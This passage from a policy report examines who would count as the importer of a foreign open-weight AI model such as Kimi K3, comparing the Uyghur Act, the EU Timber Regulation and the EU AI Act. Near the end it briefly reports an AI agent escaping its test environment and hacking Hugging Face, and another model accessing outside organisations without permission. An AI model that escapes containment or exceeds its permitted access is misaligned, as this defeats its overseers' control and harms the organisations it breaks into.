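Producers have adapted to the Uyghur Act in ways that keep forced labour out of American imports without reducing it much. The largest Chinese solar manufacturers run separate production lines, with non-Chinese polysilicon, for panels bound for the United States, and can sell their other panels elsewhere. In KPMG's survey, 45 per cent of companies that had a shipment stopped had re-exported it to another country. According to Chinese government figures, there were over three million labour transfers in Xinjiang in 2023, more than the year before.

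Some Xinjiang material also reaches the United States through third countries. Vietnam accounted for 34 per cent of the shipments that customs had inspected by late 2023, the same share as China (Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement*). That figure doesn't measure rerouting, because Vietnamese factories also sew Chinese cloth as ordinary business and the share depends on where customs chose to look. But it does mean that an officer can learn little from a "made in Vietnam" label. Plastic from Xinjiang increasingly passes through commodity traders whose sources are hard to trace, according to CSIS. Customs has three laboratories that can identify a material's origin from its isotopes, a method that suits cotton and tomatoes.

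### The three laws compared

| | Food supplier programme | Timber Regulation | Uyghur Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The importer must keep a file; the FDA must find it missing or inadequate | The authority must show that the importer left more than a negligible risk | The importer must clear the goods once customs suspects a link |
| Goods held until cleared | Only after an earlier failure | Rarely | Yes, if customs stops them |
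| Public list | Import alerts naming firms | Official opinions on countries, none on firms | A whole region, plus 144 firms by January 2025 |
| Number of importers | Tens of thousands | About 143,000 | Any importer, but checks concentrate on a few sectors |
| Disguising origin | Possible, with less reason to do so | Easy, with false papers or processing in another country | Easy several tiers back, harder where isotope tests work |

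The Uyghur Act, which has had the clearest effect on buying, puts the burden of proof on the importer, holds the goods and publishes a list. These features reinforce each other. Importers can see from the list whom to avoid, ignoring it is expensive because their goods are held, and officials don't have to prove a case against each factory. The number of importers and the ease of disguising a product's origin explain less of the difference between laws. Timber does have far too many importers for its few inspectors, but false origin is a serious problem under the Uyghur Act too.

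This is weak evidence. Almost any explanation will fit three laws and five features, and the Uyghur Act differs from the others in other ways too. Congress gave customs about $99 million to enforce it in the 2022 fiscal year, while several EU countries had two or three officials for timber. Solar importers are often large companies with nervous investors, while many of the food importers in the FDA's letters are small wholesalers. The results are also hard to compare because they are inspectors' citations for food, an estimate from trade statistics for timber, and changes of supplier for Xinjiang goods. The food programme might have prevented a great deal of illness that these numbers would not show.

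Comparisons within a single law are more convincing. The German carmaker's behaviour changed when the government listed its supplier, while the rest of the Uyghur Act stayed the same. Teak from Myanmar kept arriving despite an official warning, because authorities seldom stopped it. Enforcement slumped in 2025 while the presumption and the list were both still in force, so neither has much effect if officers stop only 14 shipments in a month. The EU deforestation law will add a fourth case of a different kind, since importers face no presumption but must file evidence before customs releases their goods. It cannot produce useful results before 2027.

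## Who would count as the importer of an open-weight model?

The Timber Regulation placed its duty on whoever first sold the wood in the EU. That rule is harder to apply to an AI model, because nobody records its arrival and one upload can supply every country at once. We can follow Kimi K3 from Beijing to its users and ask who first makes it available in the country, who earns money from it, who knows it is there, and who could withdraw it. The first question comes from the legal definition of an importer, and the others bear on whether holding a given party responsible would do any good.

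### Four routes from Beijing to Ohio

Moonshot sold access to K3 through its own website, apps and API (a connection that lets other programs send requests) for eleven days before it published the weights on Hugging Face. After that, a cloud company could resell a host's service, and an integrator could build that service into a tool.

Suppose an insurer in Ohio wants K3 to help write its claims software. It can get the model in four ways.

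| Route | Who first makes K3 available in the US | Who earns from it | Who knows it is K3 | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service on an American cloud | The host, or the cloud that sells the host's service | Host, cloud and usually Moonshot | Everyone, including the insurer | Host or cloud, for all customers at once |
| Coding tool built on K3 | The tool's host, or the toolmaker if it runs K3 itself | Toolmaker, any host and sometimes Moonshot | The toolmaker; the insurer only if told | The toolmaker, by switching models |
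| The insurer runs K3 itself | Nobody sells it; the insurer fetches its own copy | Sellers of chips and servers | The insurer | Only the insurer |
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot, from abroad | Moonshot | The insurer and Moonshot | Moonshot, at any time |

The insurer could probably get K3 most easily through its existing cloud account. Three days after the weights came out, K3 was available through Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models. Microsoft handles procurement, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks AI, an American company that specialises in running open models, supplies the computing, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3*, lists Fireworks as the publisher, describes the service as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data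 will leave Microsoft's systems. Either company could plausibly be the importer, because Fireworks put the copy on a server and Microsoft deals with the customer.

Large American cloud providers were offering Chinese models well before K3. Microsoft began hosting the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and said that it had tested the model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls this the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It added Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in February 2026 (Savage 2026, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*), and the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Moonshot AI* lists K2.5 and one older Kimi model. The chipmaker NVIDIA runs a trial service for K3 and states that it neither owns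 nor developed the model. All these companies know which models they are offering, but several stress that the models are not their own.

### When the customer doesn't know

The insurer's programmers might instead subscribe to a coding tool. Just Security reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two major AI coding platforms, have integrated models from Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Replit, which sells a similar tool, tested K3 soon after its release. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, called K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in an interview for *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

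Customers may not learn what they are using. In March 2026 Cursor launched its own coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. A user found the Kimi name in the tool's traffic. Cursor confirmed the model's origin, and a co-founder said that leaving it out had been a mistake. Cursor had accessed K2.5 through Fireworks and trained it much further, so Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor had each contributed to what customers used. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies taking on such risks unwittingly.

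K3's licence does little to prevent this. A product must display the name "Kimi K3" only if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Even then, the name isn't required if the product gets K3 from Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners". An importer of chargers has to put the maker's name on every one, but the Ohio insurer would see no comparable label showing that its coding tool runs on K3.

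### When nobody in the country sells it

If the insurer downloads Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and runs it for its own staff, it would not be an importer under the EU's general definition, because it does not supply the model to anyone else. The firms that earn money from the arrangement sell hardware. Dell's section of Hugging Face matches K3 to a specific Dell server, and Forlini points out that Nvidia benefits from open models because the companies that run them need chips.

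Nor can anyone outside the insurer take the copy back. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that a developer can no longer see how people use its model once the weights are out. A fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity*.

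Moonshot has the same power over its own service. A customer there contracts with Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. and its affiliates under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) shows that someone abroad can use the service with an account key and one typed command, paying $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $10 per million of output. The user is in much the same position as the woman in Lyon who ordered her charger from Shenzhen, except that no parcel passes through customs.

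A foreign developer's own service can also reach Americans before the weights do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the new model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. Before the weights were released, Americans could use K3.1 Pro, but no American host could have downloaded it. A duty on the first domestic supplier would have applied to nobody during that time, or at most to firms reselling Moonshot's service.

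### How many businesses use these models?

The answer depends heavily on what a source counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a poor measure of business use, because an automated program may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a host can download a model once and serve thousands of companies.

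*State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over a year, and close to 30 per cent in some weeks. These figures measure real use, but only by customers of a marketplace that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. They leave out big companies with direct cloud contracts and anyone who self-hosts.

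Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025. It estimated that open-weight models from any country had 11 per cent of the business market, and that Chinese open-weight models had about 1 per cent of all use. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, whose models compete with these. The survey also relies on what managers know, so it would miss a Chinese model built into a coding tool without their knowledge.

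Revenue is the closest available measure of the size of Moonshot's own service. Its annual recurring revenue, roughly its current monthly subscription and usage income times twelve, passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to Chinese press reports cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The figure includes Chinese customers and does not show how many customers are businesses.

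The figures are compatible because Chinese models can be popular with developers who choose models one by one and still be rare in the official purchases of large companies. All four figures predate K3, so business use has probably grown since. None of them breaks down use by the four routes, and a regulator would need that breakdown before deciding whom to make responsible.

### Why the largest models pass through few hosts

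K3 is expensive to run well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends "64 or more accelerators" (specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic) joined by very fast connections. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights) for each token, but all 896 have to sit in memory because the next token could need any of them. A host with many chips can spread the experts across them and serve many customers at once, which lowers the cost of each answer.

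The figure of 64 is a recommendation for efficiency, however, and the model can run on far fewer chips. The weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 288 gigabytes of memory each, 2,304 in total, so the model fits with room left for the text it is working on. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a free program for running models, gives measured speeds for a single server with eight B300s. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on sixteen older chips across two servers.

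A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars. The Ohio insurer could afford one, but it would also need engineers to keep the server running and might use it for only a few hours a day. Analysts expect few users to run K3 themselves because of the computing costs, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. Few users have both the money and a reason to avoid hosts, but those who do include criminals and foreign governments.

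The licence also limits who can host K3. Under the terms on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Such a business gives others access to the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Because the threshold counts all revenue, including that of affiliates, a large cloud company exceeds it before selling any K3 tokens and could not avoid it by setting up a small subsidiary. Companies that only embed K3 in a product feature, relay requests to another host or use it internally need no agreement.

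Willison notes that the licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, asked large businesses only to display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* explains that hosts could previously download the weights and sell access without dealing with the developer, but almost every cloud platform that resells models now has to make a deal with Moonshot. Smaller cloud companies have reportedly signed revenue-sharing agreements. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reported that in August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 per cent of what they earned from K3. The parties had not agreed how to audit the token counts or what data Moonshot could see.

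This makes a large host look much more like the Rotterdam wholesaler. It has chosen a supplier, signed a contract and agreed to share its earnings, and it could refuse to sign without test reports. A developer that wants 30 per cent of a cloud company's sales has some reason to provide those reports. But Moonshot could drop the clause from its next licence, and other developers' licences don't have one. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a list of licence terms, says DeepSeek's V4 models are under the permissive MIT licence, so a host can sell them without DeepSeek's agreement.

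### The models that fit on one machine

Hobbyists and small companies have already made versions of K3 that need no data centre, mainly by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* lists a version of 594 gigabytes, 62 per cent smaller than the original. Unsloth gives its "top-1 accuracy" as about 79 per cent, which seems to mean how often it picks the same next token as the full model. A larger version, at 861 gigabytes, reaches about 90 per cent. Unsloth says the smaller version needs at least 610 gigabytes of memory, which a Mac Studio desktop computer can supply if connected to a second device.

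*Kimi K3 REAP640 IQ1 S GGUF*, another adaptation, goes further by deleting 256 of the 896 experts, chosen because they contribute little on English text and code. At 441 gigabytes, it runs on one Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. Its makers sacrificed its Chinese and Japanese, but they report that it still solves real programming tasks. Neither version is as good as K3, and both are probably slow. Someone who wants to write code in private, or to do something a host would forbid, may accept these drawbacks.

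Older and smaller models are even easier to run. The previous generation's Kimi K2.6 needs about 350 gigabytes in compressed form, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, and other developers publish models that run on an ordinary laptop. Supply is therefore concentrated only for the largest models at full quality, and it becomes less concentrated as hardware gets cheaper. Someone who compresses K3 and uploads the result, sometimes under a pseudonym, has published a different file from Moonshot's, and a regulator would have to decide whether that person is a second developer.

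### The repository, the host and the integrator

Hugging Face is closer to an online marketplace than to a wholesaler, though on a literal reading it might seem to be the importer, because it is the first American company to handle the weights and can delete the download page. It did not order K3 from Moonshot, does not sell it and stores far too many models to examine each one. It is also less involved than Amazon was with the goods in its warehouses, since it takes no payment for the download. Deleting the page would achieve less than stopping a container of chargers, because Moonshot also offers the weights on ModelScope, a Chinese repository. The case for treating Hugging Face as an importer is stronger where it does more than store files, as when it and Dell present K3 as ready to run on a named server.

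A host resembles an importer much more closely. It selects the model, earns money from each request and can stop serving it to every customer in an afternoon. Its service is less like an imported product, because customers receive answers and never the weights. The word "first" is also hard to apply. In EU product law, "placing on the market" refers to each individual item, so two wholesalers that each bring in 5,000 of the same charger are both importers, each for its own batch. If a regulator treated each host's running copy as an item, every host would be an importer for its own service. If it treated K3 as a single item that entered the market once, only the first supplier would have an importer's duties, and a host that arrived a week later would be a distributor. Treating each copy as an item seems much more workable, because otherwise those duties would fall on whichever supplier happened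 to be quickest on 27 July.

Microsoft's arrangement with Fireworks shows that "host" can mean two companies. Fireworks controls the model, and Microsoft controls access to very many customers. Making both responsible would avoid an argument about which of them made the sale. A third company may rent out the servers without knowing what runs on them, and there seems little reason to count it as an importer.

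The integrator knows the most about what the model is for. Cursor knows that its model writes code, while Fireworks handles requests of every sort. An integrator can also limit what the model does inside its tool, or replace it with another model without the customer noticing. But a host has usually made the model available already, so the integrator looks more like a manufacturer that buys in a component. It becomes the first domestic supplier if it runs the weights itself or buys access directly from Moonshot. There are also far more integrators than hosts, and the difficulty of inspecting 143,000 timber importers is a reason for caution about giving every integrator the full set of duties.

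A regulator could decide who counts as the importer by using an order of priority, like the one the EU uses to identify a responsible person for a charger. The duties would fall first on a domestic host that sells access to the model, and on the integrator only if it doesn't get the model through such a host. The EU's AI Act does not use this order, and such a rule would not cover an insurer that runs K3 on its own server.

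## What does the EU AI Act require when the developer is abroad?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has an importer role for AI systems but not for AI models. A system is a finished program, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. A model such as Kimi K3 is one part of a system and needs other components, such as a user interface. The Act places the duties for a model on its provider, normally the developer, wherever it is based, and usually requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU. A European firm takes over the provider's duties only in unusual cases.

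### Importers of AI systems

Article 3(6) defines an importer as a person or firm in the EU that places on the market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside it. Suppose a company in Utrecht sells a Chinese program that ranks job applicants, under the maker's name. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so Article 23 gives the company duties much like those of the folding-chair importer. It must check that the maker has put the program through the required assessment, written the technical documentation, added the CE mark and instructions, and appointed an authorised representative. It may not sell the program if it has reason to believe that it breaks the rules or that its papers are forged.

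These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Even after 2027, the importer duties will barely cover open-weight models. Article 23 concerns the program's documentation and does not require the Utrecht company to examine the model inside. The Munich company that built a heating app on a Kimi model is a provider rather than an importer, because the app carries the company's own name. The app is probably not high-risk.

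### What a model's developer must do

The Act's rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. That is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

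In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission lists what every provider of such a model must do:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering the design, the training process, the data, the computing power and the energy used;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to use it properly;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of having their work used for training;
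- publish a summary of the training content;
- if it is outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative there before placing the model on the market.

Under Article 54, the representative must check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and respond to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. The representative for a charger has less to do and mostly keeps papers. But Article 101, which sets the fines, applies to providers and not to their representatives, so an AI provider's representative risks much less than a wholesaler that bought the goods.

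A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Their providers must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their servers against theft and attack.

### When a developer uploads its weights

Under paragraph 53 of the guidelines, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first uploads the model to a public repository for download. Offering the model through an API, a cloud service or a mobile app also counts. Under paragraph 51, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's repository is the model's provider, so Moonshot, not Hugging Face, is the provider of K3.

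Moonshot had probably placed K3 on the EU market before the upload, because it had already sold access through its own service for eleven days. Unless an exemption applied, it should have had a representative in the EU by 16 July 2026.

Under paragraph 23, the Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained K3 further instead of starting again. If that is correct, Moonshot must update K3's documentation to cover K3.1 Pro but has no new model to declare.

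This reading might help Moonshot with its older models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this later deadline applies to each model throughout its life. Willison dates Kimi K2 to July 2025. If Moonshot developed K2.5 and K2.6 from the same training run, they share K2's deadline, even though Microsoft added K2.5 to its catalogue only in 2026.

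For the AI Act, the European Commission in effect treats K3 as entering the market once, brought in by Moonshot, rather than again with each host's copy. A host in Frankfurt that downloads K3 and sells access to it unchanged did not develop the model and was not the first to supply it, so it has no duties under the rules for models. The Commission limits this reading to the AI Act, so it does not settle whether the same host is liable for damages under the new product liability rules.

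### A model with an unrestricted licence

K3's licence grants rights to "any person" and names no territory. Moonshot AI requires users to obey applicable laws, but this does not exclude users in the EU. Under paragraph 57, a developer that supplies its model to a firm on the EU market is the model's provider. If the firm builds the model into a product, it may be the provider of the resulting system.

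So the Munich company has the duties for its heating app, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI, while Moonshot has the duties for the model. If Moonshot breaks the rules, the company can complain to the AI Office through a channel the Office has opened for this. But the company does not have to check whether Moonshot has a representative, a copyright policy or a published summary of its training content, whereas the folding-chair importer must make sure that the manufacturer's documentation exists before selling any chairs.

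Large European companies are in the same position. Zhang Ying (2026) reports on the Chinese news site Huxiu that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing product designs. As long as Alibaba has not excluded the EU, it remains the provider of Qwen, and Siemens is responsible only for its own software.

### A model whose licence excludes the EU

The Chinese company Tencent instead licensed Hunyuan Image 3.0, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, worldwide except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). Using, changing or distributing the model in those places is "unlicensed and unauthorized", and the ban also covers the pictures it produces.

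Suppose a company in Milan builds a poster-making app on this model and sells it in Italy. Under paragraph 58, if a developer first supplies a model outside the EU market and somebody else then builds it into a system sold in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market once the system is. Under paragraph 59, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use inside products meant for the EU. If it has, the firm that built the model into its product becomes the model's provider.

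Tencent has clearly excluded the EU, so the Milan company becomes the provider of Hunyuan Image 3.0 if the model's training passed 10^23 operations, as it very probably did. The Munich company does not become the provider of K3, because Moonshot has not excluded anyone in the EU. Like the Milan company, a European insurer that built a claims tool on an excluded model for its own staff would become the model's provider, since paragraph 59 also covers systems that a firm puts into service without selling them.

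The rule prevents a model from being used in the EU without a provider. But the new provider did not train the model and has no contract with the company that did.

| Provider's duty | What the Milan company could do |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Describe the design from the published files, but not the training process, the data or the energy used |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Most of it, from Tencent's published documentation and its own tests |
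| Copyright policy | Adopt one for its own future training, but not find out whether Tencent ignored owners who had opted out |
| Summary of training content | Nothing reliable, unless Tencent has published the facts |
| Safety tests, if the model had systemic risk | Run them on its own copy, at considerable cost |

Tencent has no reason to help a firm that is breaking its licence. Under paragraph 111 of the guidelines, providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 need not retrain them, and can disclose and justify gaps where information about the training data is unavailable. Hunyuan Image 3.0 came out in September 2025, so this allowance does not cover it. A regulator that made European firms answer for foreign models would need to make a similar allowance, because those firms cannot reconstruct what a foreign developer copied from the internet.

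Few firms are likely to become providers this way, because a careful company would read the licence and choose another model. That leaves firms that do not read licences or do not care about them. In the Commission's examples, paragraph 59 treats a firm that builds an excluded model into a system as a provider, but does not mention a host that only sells access to the model.

The rule also lets developers shed their duties by adding one line to a licence, which does not stop Europeans from downloading the model. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, an opinion article by Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), makes this point about Meta, which declined to release some of its Llama models officially in the EU although anyone there could get them from the download site Ollama.

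Tencent has since dropped the exclusion for its main language model. The trial version, *Hy3 preview*, came out in April 2026 under Tencent's own licence, and its download page showed 60,712 downloads in a single month. The full version, described on Tencent's *Hy3* page, is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reported that the earlier restrictions had hindered adoption. On the Hy3 discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and "removing the EU license blocks". Developers that want European programmers to build on their models therefore have a commercial reason not to exclude them. By dropping the exclusion, Tencent took back the provider's role that it had been leaving to its European users.

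### Retraining somebody else's model

Many firms retrain an open-weight model before using it. Under paragraph 62, a firm that does this becomes the provider of the retrained model only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 treats this condition as met when the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 operations.

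Firms often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers don't disclose it. If a firm can't estimate the figure either, paragraph 64 substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The Commission expected few firms to cross this threshold at first. Cursor, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, could be one of them. Someone who compresses K3 to fit on a desktop computer, or removes some of its experts, does little or no training and stays far below the threshold.

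The one-third figure is a poor guide to danger, however. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the computing power originally used to train it, and may change the risk more than a year of expensive training on legal documents would. Because the figure is only indicative, a regulator could argue from paragraph 62 that such a change significantly alters systemic risk. But a firm that relied on the figure would have a strong reply, because the Commission chose it partly so that firms could know their legal position.

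A firm that retrains a model enough to cross the threshold has lighter duties than the Milan company. Under paragraph 68, its documentation, copyright policy and summary need to cover only its own changes and data. The Milan company changed nothing, yet as the guidelines are worded, it would have to document the whole model. This seems backwards, because the firm with enough computing power for a big retraining run is also the one with the expertise to investigate the original model.

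### The open-source exemption

Providers of some open models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative. The European Commission's reason is that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

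To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, information about the design and instructions for use, and let everyone use, change and redistribute the model freely. Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including extra licensing above a certain number of users and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Requiring payment for use above a certain scale also rules out the exemption, because it counts as making money from the model. A developer can sell optional services alongside a free model without losing the exemption. The exemption in the new product liability rules is stricter on this point, since a firm can lose it by supplying free software in the course of business.

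K3 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. Its licence requires hosts above a revenue limit to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which looks like the kind of term the Commission meant to exclude. Moonshot would therefore need a representative in the EU and full documentation whatever the model's risk level. DeepSeek's V4 models and Tencent's Hy3 have standard open-source licences, so they have a much better claim to the exemption.

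No licence helps a provider whose model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers rarely publish the total, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so

total operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens.

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. That share of its 2.8 trillion weights is 50 billion, but the number in use must be higher because some weights are always active. With 50 billion active weights, K3 would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 33 trillion tokens, so in practice it would pass somewhat sooner. Moonshot must also count later training and the computing power it used to generate private training data. A model of K3's size and quality could easily have passed the threshold. Hy3 uses only 21 billion weights at a time and would need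 about 79 trillion tokens, so it has a better chance of staying below.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider benchmark scores as well as computing power. Moonshot would find this hard to argue for K3.1 Pro, which by Franzen's account scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index, though it could point out that the best closed models are ahead. Adding safeguards does not support a provider's case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

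### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its powers come in stages (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if needed. It can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers commitments in response, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

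Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and will use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit in charge of this work had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The New York Times put the number at about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the unit. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030, Christoph writes.

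The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that acts as representative for providers of general-purpose models, found the Office cooperative until August. He now reads the requests as a sign that it expects providers to have their documents ready and their representatives in place.

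The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing developers that had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

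Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether any were Chinese. Some recipients of the copyright requests probably were, since Cerqueira Da Costa reports that only 12 per cent of Chinese open models come with basic information about their training data, although 88 per cent are accessible in the EU. It is also unclear whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba has a representative, because the Act does not require anyone to publish the names. Zhang found no Chinese model developer among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate, voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. This is weak evidence about whether these companies comply with the duties for models, but it suggests that they are not eager to engage with EU regulators.

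The recipients of information requests known by name are American. In October, Virkkunen said that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

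In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, three civil society groups, supported by some researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also asked for the EU to have the capacity to verify what providers declare about their own models, such as how much computing power they used. That capacity matters even more when the developer is in Beijing, because EU officials cannot visit its offices.

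### If a developer ignored the AI Office

If Moonshot did not answer a request about K3, the Commission would send another and could then fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the previous financial year's turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $100 million a year in March 2026, so its maximum fine would probably be €15 million for now.

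Fines would be hard to collect from a developer abroad. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, has not paid fines totaling about €100 million from five European data protection authorities, according to Cerqueira Da Costa. He argues that developers like Moonshot would be even harder to collect from, because they have no assets in the EU and earn nothing there from models they give away. He overstates the point about earnings, since Moonshot could lose the European customers of its paid service. His argument applies much better to developers that only publish model files.

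The Office could test K3 without Moonshot's help, because anyone can download the model and the Commission can afford to rent the servers. The Office's power to demand access matters for closed models. Its experts could measure how well K3 writes attack code, or how easily a user can get it to do so. They would not learn what data Moonshot used or whether the company respected copyright, which the documentation is supposed to cover. A representative would not help much either, since it would have to resign once it had reason to think that Moonshot was breaking the rules.

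The Commission could also tell Moonshot to withdraw K3 from the EU market. If Moonshot complied, it could block European customers from its own service and delete the download page. If it refused, the Commission might try to use the Digital Services Act to make Hugging Face remove the page, though that law covers illegal content and a model file doesn't clearly qualify. Neither step would remove existing copies.

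The Commission's power to require measures applies to providers. An order to withdraw K3 would therefore bind Moonshot in Beijing, but the Frankfurt host could apparently keep selling access to the model, even though EU authorities could easily act against it. The Munich company could also keep K3 in its heating app. National authorities could order the app off the market if it were dangerous or broke the rules for AI systems, but they would have to show this separately for each product built on the model.

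## What has been proposed in the United States?

Most of the American proposals put the burden on the domestic firm, whereas the AI Act puts it mostly on the developer. As of early December 2026, however, no federal rule made American hosts or integrators responsible for a foreign developer's model.

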